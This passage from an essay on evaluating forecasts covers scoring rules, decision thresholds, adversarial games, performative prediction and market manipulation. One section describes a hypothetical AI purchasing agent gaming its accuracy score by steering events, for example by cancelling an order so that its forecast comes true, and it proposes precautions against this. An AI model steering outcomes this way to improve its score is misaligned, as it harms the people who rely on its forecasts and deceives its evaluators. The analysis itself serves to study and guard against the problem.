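p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the owner's action threshold. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists thresholds from studies of real decisions: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for fuelling aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Heating the trees doesn't affect whether frost comes, so here the owner can decide what to do by comparing an accurate probability of frost with the threshold.

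The Brier score summarises how useful a forecast is to people with different thresholds. To see how, set L to 1, so that the cost of heating equals the threshold c, and count only the cost that perfect foresight would have avoided. Someone who heats the trees on a frost-free night wastes c. Someone who is caught by frost loses 1 when spending c would have prevented it, a waste of 1 − c. Now take a forecast f and average the waste over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If frost comes, only people with thresholds above f have left their trees unheated, and the average waste is

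∫ (1 − c) dc from f to 1 = (1 − f)²/2.

If there is no frost, the people with thresholds below f have heated their trees for nothing, and the average is

∫ c dc from 0 to f = f²/2.

Both results are half the Brier score, so a forecaster's Brier score is twice the avoidable loss from acting on its forecasts, averaged over all thresholds with equal weight.

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is an average of this kind. The rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals, gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1 count most.

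Levinstein (2017) concludes in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right scoring rule depends on which decisions someone expects to face. A homeowner buying fire insurance cares a lot about the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire. Someone planning a picnic only needs to know roughly whether rain is more likely than not.

### When the better score leads to the worse decision

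Nobody faces all thresholds at once, so the average can mislead someone with one particular decision to make. Suppose the true risk of frost is 30% on half of the nights and 90% on the other half. Heating costs 2 and a lost crop costs 10, which makes the threshold 0.2. Two forecasters advise the owner:

| Forecaster | Nights with a 30% risk | Nights with a 90% risk | Expected Brier score | Expected cost per night |
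|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says 18%, owner does not heat, cost 3 | Says 90%, owner heats, cost 2 | 0.157 | 2.5 |
| B | Says 30%, owner heats, cost 2 | Says 70%, owner heats, cost 2 | 0.170 | 2.0 |

A has the better Brier score, but following A costs the owner 25% more than following B. A's error is smaller, but it matters because 18% and 30% are on opposite sides of the owner's threshold. B's error does no harm because 70% and 90% are both far above it. For an owner with a threshold of 0.8, B's error would matter and A's would not. A is miscalibrated, so with a long enough record the owner could learn to read its 18% as 30%.

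*Probability Contracts* (2026) provides a real example from language models. It averaged two probabilities that a model gave for the same event through different interfaces. The average always has an expected Brier score at least as good as that of picking one of the two at random. Yet in 3 of 20 combinations of model setup and cost, acting on the average cost more than acting on the random pick, although deferring every decision would have cost less than either in those three cases.

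Rare dangers make the problem worse. Suppose a surprise attack has a 4% chance and would do 50 units of harm, while putting troops on alert does 1. The threshold for an alert is then 2%. A forecaster who says 1% instead of 4% adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, but doubles the expected harm from 1 to 2 because the troops are not put on alert. A tester would need about 1,300 such questions to detect the difference in score reliably, according to the sample-size formula in the earlier section on scoring.

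*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) offers a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible range of decision thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. A tester can also plot the average decision loss at each threshold, producing what *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, its forecasts are better for every decision-maker, but if the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the decision. A tester who knows roughly what a system will have to decide should report one of these measures alongside the ordinary score.

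### The two-pass game

All of this assumes that the action doesn't affect the event. Levinstein states this explicitly, noting that carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain. The assumption fails against an opponent who chooses what to do based on what you are likely to do.

Suppose a defender can guard one of two mountain passes each night, and an attacker picks one to raid. A raid on the guarded pass does no damage. A raid on the unguarded pass costs the defender 2 in the north and 1 in the south, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The defender's losses are:

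| | Attack north | Attack south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard north | 0 | 1 |
| Guard south | 2 | 0 |

If the attacker goes north with probability a, the defender loses 1 − a on average by guarding the north and 2a by guarding the south. These are equal when a = 1/3. If the defender guards the north with probability g, the attacker gains 2(1 − g) on average by attacking the north and g by attacking the south. These are equal when g = 2/3. These probabilities form an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The defender then loses 2/3 per night on average.

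Suppose the defender now has a perfect forecaster, who correctly puts the chance of a northern attack at one in three. The expected loss is then 2/3 whether the defender guards the north or the south, so the forecast gives no reason to prefer either. The defender needs to know how often to guard each pass, and that depends on what the attacker would gain from attacking each one. If the defender guards the north two nights in three, both passes are equally good targets, while any other mix makes one of them better.

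Tiny errors in the forecast can also do great damage. A forecast of 32% has an expected Brier score only 0.0002 worse than the correct forecast. But a defender who trusts it will guard the south, and if they do so every night, the attacker will soon start raiding the north. The next table shows the results once the attacker has learned the defender's habits.

| How often the defender guards the north | Attacker's best reply | Expected Brier score of a correct forecast | Defender's loss per night |
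|---|---|---|---|
| Never | North every night | 0 | 2 |
| Half the time | North every night | 0 | 1 |
| Two nights in three | Either (north one night in three at equilibrium) | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| Three nights in four | South every night | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always | South every night | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker knows that a defender always guards the south, the defender can forecast a northern attack with certainty. It gets a perfect Brier score of 0 but loses 2 every night. The defender with the smallest losses has the worst Brier score of the five, so a ranking by forecasting accuracy would put it last. Its attacker is hard to forecast because the defender's unpredictability leaves no clear best target.

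A defender who foresees a northern attack can counter it by moving troops north, but if the attacker finds out, the next raid will come in the south. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this problem with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess where the other will get off the train. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, Morgenstern reconsidered the paradox after his work with John von Neumann on game theory showed that it had an equilibrium solution.

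The equilibrium mix limits the defender's average loss without any forecast. A defender who guards the north two nights in three loses 2/3 on average whatever the attacker does, and can work out that mix from the stakes alone. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) solve a more general version with any number of targets. The defender commits to a mix, and the attacker then makes the best reply to it.

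Forecasting becomes valuable again when the attacker has a habit. If 60% of raids come in the north whatever the defender does, guarding the north every night gives an expected loss of only 0.4, compared with 0.667 for the equilibrium mix. But this also makes the defender predictable, and the attacker may have created the habit as bait. To decide whether to exploit the habit, the defender has to estimate how the attacker would respond to the change, which is a separate question from where the next raid will come.

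### Calibrated forecasts and correlated equilibrium

The defender could also keep updating its forecasts as the attacker changes. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) worked out what happens when both sides do this. Two players repeat a game many times. Before each round, each player estimates the probabilities of the other's next action and then plays a best response, the action that does best against that forecast. The players can use any forecasting method, as long as the forecasts are calibrated in the long run.

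Foster and Vohra proved that the overall frequencies of play then approach a correlated equilibrium. An umpire could produce such an equilibrium by drawing a pair of actions at random, using probabilities that both players know, and telling each player only its own action. The probabilities must be such that neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red and has no reason to stop. Foster and Vohra's players have no umpire, but their actions can still become correlated because both base their forecasts on the same history.

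The proof groups the rounds by the action a player took, such as all the nights on which the defender guarded the north. On each of those nights, guarding the north was the best response to the defender's forecast, so it was also the best response to the average of those forecasts. Because the forecasts were calibrated, that average matched how often the attacks on those nights came in the north. The defender therefore could not have done better by guarding the south on all of them. The same holds for every action of both players, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

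By similar reasoning, a defender who stays calibrated and acts on its forecasts does no worse in the long run than at equilibrium, even if the attacker is not calibrated. On nights when the defender forecasts a northern attack with probability p, such attacks happen with frequency p. The defender takes the action with the smaller expected loss, so its average loss on those nights is the smaller of 1 − p and 2p, which is never more than the equilibrium loss of 2/3. It does better than equilibrium if the attacker has a habit that the forecasts reflect.

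Foster and Vohra's method guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever the outcomes, even when an opponent chooses them. The forecasts must include some randomness, because an opponent who could predict the next forecast could always act to make it wrong.

The theorem implies that forecasts can still help a good deal against an opponent who adapts. The defender that always guards the south loses because it ignores its own forecast, and it would have done better by acting on it. But the theorem requires forecasts that stay calibrated while the opponent reacts to the actions based on them, and an excellent record in forecasting tournaments does not show that a forecaster can produce such forecasts.

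### What calibration does not guarantee

The guarantee also depends on how a player chooses when two actions look equally good. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads every round and break the tie by showing heads in even-numbered rounds and tails in odd ones. Each player's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the coins always match, so the same player wins every round. The loser could have won every round by noticing the alternation, but that requires refinement as well as calibration. The theorem rules this case out by requiring a player to make the same choice whenever it faces the same tie.

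A game can also have many correlated equilibria, some much better for the players than others. In Lloyd Shapley's example, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match, and the second scores a point if its number comes next after the first player's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise nobody scores. Picking at random is one correlated equilibrium, and it gives each player an average of 1/3 of a point per round. In another, the players avoid the combinations in which nobody scores, and each averages 1/2. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium can be reached with some calibrated forecasting method. Two pairs of players could therefore be equally well calibrated and get very different scores.

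One of the most natural ways to forecast an opponent, assuming that it will choose each action as often as it has in the past, also fails in Shapley's game. Game theorists call this base-rate forecast fictitious play. It eventually works in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the two-pass game. In Shapley's game, two players who forecast each other this way cycle through the same six combinations for ever, staying longer in each one every time, and never approach a correlated equilibrium. The forecast fails because the opponent's behaviour keeps changing in response to the forecaster's own.

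Foster and Vohra's players also look only at the current round. Suppose two armies each get 3 a day while both observe a ceasefire and 1 a day while both violate it. If only one violates it, that army gets 4 and the other gets 0. Violating is better on any given day whatever the other side does, so two calibrated players who make a best response each day will violate the ceasefire every day. They will forecast each other perfectly and get 1 each. Both could get 3 if each held its fire as long as the other had done so the day before, but for that an army has to consider how its action today will change what the other side does tomorrow.

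Finally, the results hold only over many rounds, but a government may negotiate with a particular rival only a few times in a decade. In Foster and Vohra's proof, the bound on the average error per round shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

### Is anticipation most of strategy?

A defender of forecasting tests can still argue strongly that they measure most of what matters. Once someone knows what the others will do, choosing the best action is often just arithmetic. Foster and Vohra's theorem supports this, since a player with calibrated forecasts needs only the simplest rule for choosing. Adapting to others and influencing them also seem to be forms of forecasting. For example, a mediator deciding between two security guarantees will choose the one she expects to keep both sides negotiating.

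Anticipation also seems to be the scarce skill, judging by how poorly the experts did in Green and Armstrong's conflict experiments.

Once the orchard owner has a forecast, choosing is just arithmetic. In the two-pass game, the defender's options have equal expected value at the equilibrium, so arithmetic doesn't favor either one, but the defender still has to mix them in the right proportions. A good forecaster can still choose badly even when the only opponent is a market price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money, although several forecast better than the market. A forecasting question also comes with its possible answers already written, whereas a mediator has to think of the guarantee before she can forecast its effects.

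Foster and Vohra's theorem shows that calibrated forecasting is one way to reach a correlated equilibrium. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, describes a simpler way that requires no sophisticated prediction. Each player looks back at how much better it would have done with a different action and becomes more likely to switch when the difference is large. A defender that has guarded the south through ten northern raids has lost 20 and would have lost nothing by guarding the north, so it will probably move, without having to estimate where the next raid will come. A system could therefore do badly on a forecasting benchmark and still be hard to exploit in a repeated game.

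Adaptation and influence are in principle forms of forecasting, but they depend on forecasts of how others will respond to one's own actions. A mediator needs to know what each side will do if she offers a particular guarantee, and a defender needs to know how the attacker will respond if he guards the north for a month. The questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus are mostly about events the forecaster has no part in. People or systems that are good at those questions may also be good at predicting responses to their own actions, but showing this requires testing them on both.

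The conflict experiments do show that anticipating people's actions is difficult. But the role-playing groups were the most accurate, so perhaps skill in dealing with people helps someone anticipate them, as well as the reverse.

An AI system's forecasting score deserves the most weight when the other party does not respond to the person using the forecast. A small exporter who wants to know whether the central bank will cut interest rates needs little more than an accurate probability, because the bank will never hear of the exporter's decision. The same score deserves much less weight when a government is negotiating with a rival that studies and adapts to everything it does.

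## When the forecast or the forecaster changes the outcome

Testers who score forecasts assume that the forecast has no effect on the event. This is nearly true when the tester keeps the forecast private until the deadline. But people act on published forecasts, and a forecaster with a stake in the result may try to influence it. If the forecast or the forecaster helped cause the outcome, an accurate forecast is weaker evidence that the forecaster can anticipate events.

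### Simon's argument about election forecasts

A navigation service's forecast of light traffic on a road can be self-defeating, because drivers switch to that road and fill it up. A video site's prediction that a visitor will like a video can be self-fulfilling, because the site displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give both examples in *Performative Prediction* and trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy.

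In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. He considered a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, to which some voters react. If the forecast is 0%, the actual share cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it is 100%, the actual share cannot be higher. If the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

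Suppose, for example, that a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that half a point of the vote shifts for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If voters favour the underdog, a forecast of x% produces an actual share of (77 − x/2)%. If they prefer to join the winning side (a bandwagon effect), it produces (27 + x/2)%.

| Published forecast | Actual share, underdog effect | Actual share, bandwagon effect |
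|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 51.3% | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| 52% | 51% | 53% |
| 54% | 50% | 54% |

The 52% forecast was correct while private, but publishing it makes it wrong under either effect. The published forecast that comes true is 51.3% with the underdog effect and 54% with the bandwagon effect. Publishing the 54% forecast also gives the candidate two extra points.

The argument fails if the reaction jumps. If voters care only about who is ahead, the candidate might get 48% when the forecast puts her in front and 52% when it does not, so no published share can come true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still achieve a form of calibration by choosing its forecasts partly at random. In this example, it could publish either 49.9% or 50.1%, with equal probability. Its forecasts would match the results on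 average, but it would name the wrong winner every time. Perdomo concludes that such forecasts are always achievable but often undesirable.

### When several forecasts would come true

Some reactions allow more than one forecast to come true. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is

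p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. The forecasts of 10% and 90% also have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. A forecaster who always published 90% in such cases would be perfectly calibrated, but nine banks in ten would suffer a run. Always publishing 10% instead would be just as accurate, and only one bank in ten would suffer a run.

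In choosing between these forecasts, the newspaper exercises power over the bank and its depositors, and it can't use accuracy to decide between them. Someone who checked the record afterwards would not see that the newspaper had a choice, because the outcomes would fit whichever forecast it had published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such situations to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

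### Why a proper scoring rule can reward steering

The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the probability of the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that John McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Without it, a forecaster can sometimes improve its expected score by reporting a probability it does not believe.

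If publishing a forecast of p makes an event's probability 0.64 + 0.2p, 80% is the only forecast that matches the resulting probability. Its expected Brier score is 0.160. If the forecaster publishes 90% instead, the probability rises to 82%, so the forecast is eight percentage points too high. But the expected score improves to 0.154 because the event has become more predictable.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of such effects in machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. In their framework, a model can change the data on which it will be judged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model can then do well either by learning, which means fitting conditions as they are, or by steering, which means changing conditions to make them easier to predict. In the example, raising the forecast from 80% to 90% would worsen the expected score by 0.010 if the event's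 probability stayed at 80%. But the forecast's effect on the event improves the score by 0.016, for a net improvement of 0.006.

The incentive can be much more harmful in the bank example. A forecast of 100% has the best expected Brier score, though it is not one of the three honest forecasts. It raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6%, which gives an expected score of 0.054.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness for some reactions, even when only one forecast would come true. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome zero probability. They also simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that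 are certain of different outcomes are about 1.4 apart. These were toy models, so we can't infer from this figure how large the problem is in practice.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the tester likes, provided the tester knows a limit on how strongly the event reacts to the forecast. But these rules penalize errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a class of rules for yes/no questions that removes the incentive in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

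Another approach is to repeatedly adjust the forecast to match the probability that resulted from the previous one, without rewarding the forecaster for its influence. If the forecast settles, it will be honest, but the starting point can determine which honest forecast it reaches. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 50% ends at 10%, and one who starts at 70% ends at 90%.

### Do published election forecasts affect turnout?

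Researchers have studied how strongly people react to real forecasts, most closely in the case of elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. In each of five rounds, players joined one of two teams and saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random. Voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

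When the forecast moved 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4% (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1). A move of 40 points reduced it by 6.9% (3.6 to 10.2). Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect, though they covered a much narrower range, from 40% to 60%.

A forecast that gives a candidate's chance of winning may discourage people from voting because it makes the race look less close than it is. In a survey experiment, people who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5% on average. People who read that she had an 87% chance of winning, which described the same race, expected her to get 64.6% on average.

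The game does not show that forecasts change who wins. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between the leading and trailing teams, and if both sides lose voters equally, the result stays the same. They suggest the effect may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because forecasts reached more people on the left. Andrew Gelman's *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) reviews the dispute that followed. He was convinced that the misperception exists but did not know whether it could swing an election.

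Field experiments give mixed results on whether expecting a close race makes people more likely to vote. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls suggesting that a race was close or not close. This changed what they expected but not whether they voted, and a much larger follow-up in the 2014 elections for US state governors also found little relationship between expected closeness and turnout. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* reports an experiment in seven states in which people were more likely to vote when a telephone message described a type of contest as decided by fewer votes.

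Even the direction of a published forecast's effect on vote shares is unsettled. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect, but the voting game suggests why a front-runner's supporters might stay at home. A forecaster who followed Simon's proposal to publish the share that would come true would therefore not know whether to adjust the private forecast up or down.

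Forecasts can also move markets. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50% and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

### Inside knowledge and tampering on prediction markets

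A trader on a prediction market has a direct financial reason to change the outcome. Suppose a trader spends $800 on 10,000 contracts at 8 cents each, and each contract pays $1 if an official resigns. The trader profits by bringing about the resignation for less than $9,200. The trader could instead pressure whoever writes the report used to settle the bet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions people threatening journalists to suppress information that would lose them a bet, but describes such stories as rare.

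Most of the recent cases involve alleged or suspected inside knowledge, and accusations are not proof:

- A soldier faces charges of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts predicting the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, reports the case.
- An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on companies that the firm audits, according to Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*.
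- In October 2026 the US prediction market Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, as Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reported from an unnamed source. Small long-shot bets sometimes win by luck.

An insider's trades usually make a prediction market's price more accurate, so a system that copies the price may get credit for a secret that someone else knew. The trades also make the market an unfairly hard standard for a forecaster who has only public information. Tampering changes the outcome, so a forecaster who correctly judged an event unlikely will get a bad score if someone makes it happen.

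### AI agents that both forecast and act

An agent that can send messages and spend money can steer events in ways that a system that only answers benchmark questions mostly cannot. Suppose a company asks its purchasing agent for the probability that a supplier will deliver by Friday, rewards it for accuracy, and also lets it manage the order. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The agent could improve its score by paying for a courier and forecasting close to 100%. It could more easily cancel the order and forecast 0%, which guarantees a perfect score of 0.

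This example shows which behavior the score rewards, but it isn't evidence that current agents behave that way. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system trained only on historical data may never learn to take its own influence into account. The risk is greater if developers train an agent on the outcomes of live forecasts while it is free to act, because training would then reinforce anything that improved the score, including interfering with the event. AI forecasters that trade on prediction markets already stand to gain or lose money depending on how events turn out.

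Influence also makes the score harder to interpret. A high score could mean that the agent anticipated what the supplier would do, or that it pushed the supplier into doing it. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is to "make them be there". Someone assessing strategic judgment cares about both the ability to anticipate and the ability to influence, but needs to know which one the agent has.

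An agent that never acts can still affect events if enough people consult it. Economists distinguish private forecasts, which change nothing, from public ones, and a model that gives millions of users similar answers is in effect publishing them. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by technical checks on data centres, and they gave it 1% and 2.2%. The author belongs to a movement that is putting money and energy into such a treaty, and kept supporting it. If supporters had given up because of the forecasts, the treaty would have become less likely and the forecasts would have seemed more accurate.

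### Precautions

The simplest precaution is for the tester to record each forecast with a date and, until the question resolves, show it to nobody who could affect the event. This prevents readers from reacting to the forecast, but it does not stop a forecasting agent from acting on it. So while a question is open, the agent should be able to read but not send messages, trade or publish. If the same model also works as an agent elsewhere, the tester should keep the forecasts from those copies too.

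Testers should also choose questions that the system cannot affect. One check is to ask whether the probability would change if the people involved read the forecast or received a message from the system. The answer is no for an earthquake and probably yes for a small company's decision about a contract. Questions that depend on a few people's choices are the most useful for judging strategic anticipation but also the easiest to influence, so keeping forecasts sealed matters most for them. Pastcasting avoids the problem because nobody can influence a past event, but it brings back the risk of leakage. Resolution rules can require two independent sources to guard against tampering with reports.

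If the forecasts have to be public, the tester can measure their effect by publishing a random half and sealing the rest. Detecting a ten-percentage-point change in how often events happen would take about 400 questions in each half, if each event is about as likely to happen as not.

Persuasion needs a separate test. The tester could give the system a counterpart who has to choose between two options, and toss a coin to decide which option the system argues for. The system could not do well just by forecasting the counterpart's choice, because it does not pick its side. The tester would measure influence by how much more often counterparts choose an option when the system argues for it than when it argues against it.

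## Do people who forecast well also make good decisions?

A forecasting score could still be useful evidence about decision-making if good forecasters usually made good decisions too. Employers rely on a similar link when they use exam results to predict job performance. Most of the evidence on forecasters comes from people in business and finance. It suggests that accurate forecasts help, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether skilled forecasters make better decisions.

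Several of the studies report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Suppose forecasting skill and decision-making skill both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. Of two people picked at random, the better forecaster will also be the better decision-maker about 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, this rises to about 70%.

### Japanese firms and national growth

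In a Japanese government survey each winter, listed companies forecast national economic growth for the financial year that starts in April. *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) matched 25 years of these forecasts from about 1,000 large firms with the firms' accounts. When a firm's forecast was one percentage point further from actual growth, its profit that year was about 8% lower. Profits were lower whether the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

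The firms seem to have acted on their forecasts. A firm that expected growth to be one point higher later raised its employment growth by about 0.2 points and its investment growth by about 2.5 points. If the growth doesn't come, such a firm has too many workers and machines, while a firm that wrongly expected a slump has too few.

Good management could explain both the accuracy and the profits. In *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?*, Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues found that better-managed firms made more accurate forecasts of their own sales and of national growth, even after allowing for size, age and industry. Tanaka and colleagues addressed this by comparing each firm with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between firms. They also included each firm's average error over the previous five years in the analysis. If managers' ability explained the result,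 this average should have predicted profits better than the latest error did, but only the latest error was clearly linked to profits. Errors in the following year's forecast weren't clearly linked to profits either, so low profits were probably not causing the bad forecasts.

These checks strengthen the case that an accurate forecast helps a firm, but they do little to show that skilled forecasters run firms better. A firm's error on one number in one year is partly luck, since a firm that makes pessimistic forecasts every year will look accurate in a recession. Accuracy over a longer period is a better measure of skill, and it did not predict profits. A temporary disruption, such as the departure of a chief executive, could also have worsened both the forecast and the profits in the same year.

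A forecast of national growth is also easy to turn into a decision because growth, like the frost in the orchard example, does not depend on what any one firm does.

### Share analysts and shared luck

Analysts at stockbroking firms forecast companies' earnings and also tell clients which shares to buy or sell, so researchers can check whether the better forecasters also give better advice. Loh and Mian (2006), in *Do accurate earnings forecasts facilitate superior investment recommendations?*, sorted analysts by the accuracy of their earnings forecasts. The recommendations of the most accurate fifth earned 1.27% a month more than those of the least accurate fifth, or about 16% a year, after adjusting for market-wide influences on returns.

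However, they measured accuracy and returns over the same period. Suppose an analyst expects a drug company to do well and tells clients to buy its shares. If one of its drugs then becomes an unexpected success, the same luck makes the earnings forecast look accurate and the recommendation look profitable.

To see how this inflates the link, write an analyst's forecasting score as s + u, where s is skill and u is luck. Write the recommendation score as bs + cu, where b is how much forecasting skill helps with recommendations and c is how much the same luck helps. If skill and luck are unrelated, the covariance of the two scores (how far they vary together) is

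b Var(s) + c Var(u).

The second term is positive even if skill does not help. It disappears if the researcher compares last year's forecasts with this year's recommendations, because last year's luck does not carry over.

*Forecast accuracy and stock recommendations* (Hall and Tacon, 2010) examined whether analysts who forecast accurately also make profitable stock recommendations. Analysts who had been accurate tended to stay accurate, so their accuracy was partly due to skill. But following the recommendations of those who had been accurate the year before was not profitable. Choosing analysts who had done well on both forecasts and recommendations did not help either.

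Hall and Tacon suggest one reason why accurate earnings forecasts may not lead to good share recommendations. Whatever their forecasting ability, analysts tended to recommend shares that had recently risen and were expensive relative to the company's accounting value. Share recommendations are also a hard test of decision-making, because an accurate forecast earns nothing if the price already reflects it. The same analysts might have used their forecasts well in running a company.

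Anyone who compares forecasts with decisions, in people or in AI systems, should therefore score them on separate events.

### The M6 competition

The M6 competition scored the same teams on both forecasting and investing (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). Over 12 four-week rounds from March 2022, teams forecast how 100 shares and funds would rank by return, giving the probability that each would finish in the top fifth, the second fifth and so on. They also chose a portfolio from these assets, and the organisers scored it by its return relative to its risk. The prizes totalled $300,000.

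Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, forecasting and investment scores were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Of 163 teams, 38 beat a simple benchmark at forecasting, 47 beat it at investing and 11 did both, which is about as many as we would expect if the two results were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163 ≈ 11).

Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between forecasting and decision scores among the top 20% of teams by combined rank. This is weak evidence of a link, because they had selected those teams using the same two scores, and 0.7 was the highest value among several cut-offs. The correlation was only 0.12 among the top 5% and disappeared when they included more than 40% of teams.

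The investment scores were mostly luck, so the near-zero overall result does not prove that forecasting skill is useless to investors. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) found no evidence that the teams' results differed by more than chance would produce (p = 0.926). Staněk also simulated teams that picked portfolios at random, and the top 1% of them did about as well as the top 1% of real teams.

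Luck in either score hides a real link. The correlation that a researcher should expect to observe is

true correlation × √(R_f × R_d),

where R_f and R_d are the reliabilities of the forecasting and decision scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that comes from lasting differences between teams. Suppose that R_f is 0.8 and R_d is only 0.05. Even if the best forecasters were always the best investors, the observed correlation would be about 0.2. With 138 teams, the 95% interval around the M6 result runs from about −0.13 to 0.21, so the competition cannot rule this out.

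Many teams also seem to have made little use of their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues found that the most successful investors did not put more money into the assets they forecast best, even those investors who had said beforehand that they would base their investments on their forecasts. This finding is more informative than the correlation, because an accurate forecast cannot improve a decision if the investor ignores it.

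The prizes gave teams another reason to depart from their forecasts. Only the top few won money, so a team that was behind had to overtake the leaders, which it could not do by holding the same assets. Staněk worked out a strategy that adjusted a team's portfolio to its current rank. In simulations, it substantially improved the team's chance of finishing near the top, even though the team had no ability to predict returns. The portfolios that real teams submitted were consistent with this strategy.

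### Superforecasters on reasoning tests

Laboratory problems involve less luck than investing because each has a correct answer. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used two surveys to compare superforecasters with less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and with university students. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 other forecasters and 92 students, and the second had 67, 90 and 186. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the problems, two from the first survey followed by two from the second.

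| Problem | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to order a medical test that cannot change the treatment | 71 | 63 | 38 |
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77 | 63 | 54 |
| Find the chance of HIV after a positive test | 78 | 49 | 44 |
| Find the chance of breast cancer after a positive scan | 40 | 18 | 11 |

The first two problems require a choice. In the first, a patient has an 80% chance of one disease and otherwise has one of two rarer ones. A test can tell the two rarer diseases apart but reveals nothing about the common one. The doctor should treat the common disease whatever the result, so the test is pointless. Superforecasters clearly did better than the students on this problem, but their lead over the other forecasters could be due to chance. On the second problem, they clearly did better than both groups.

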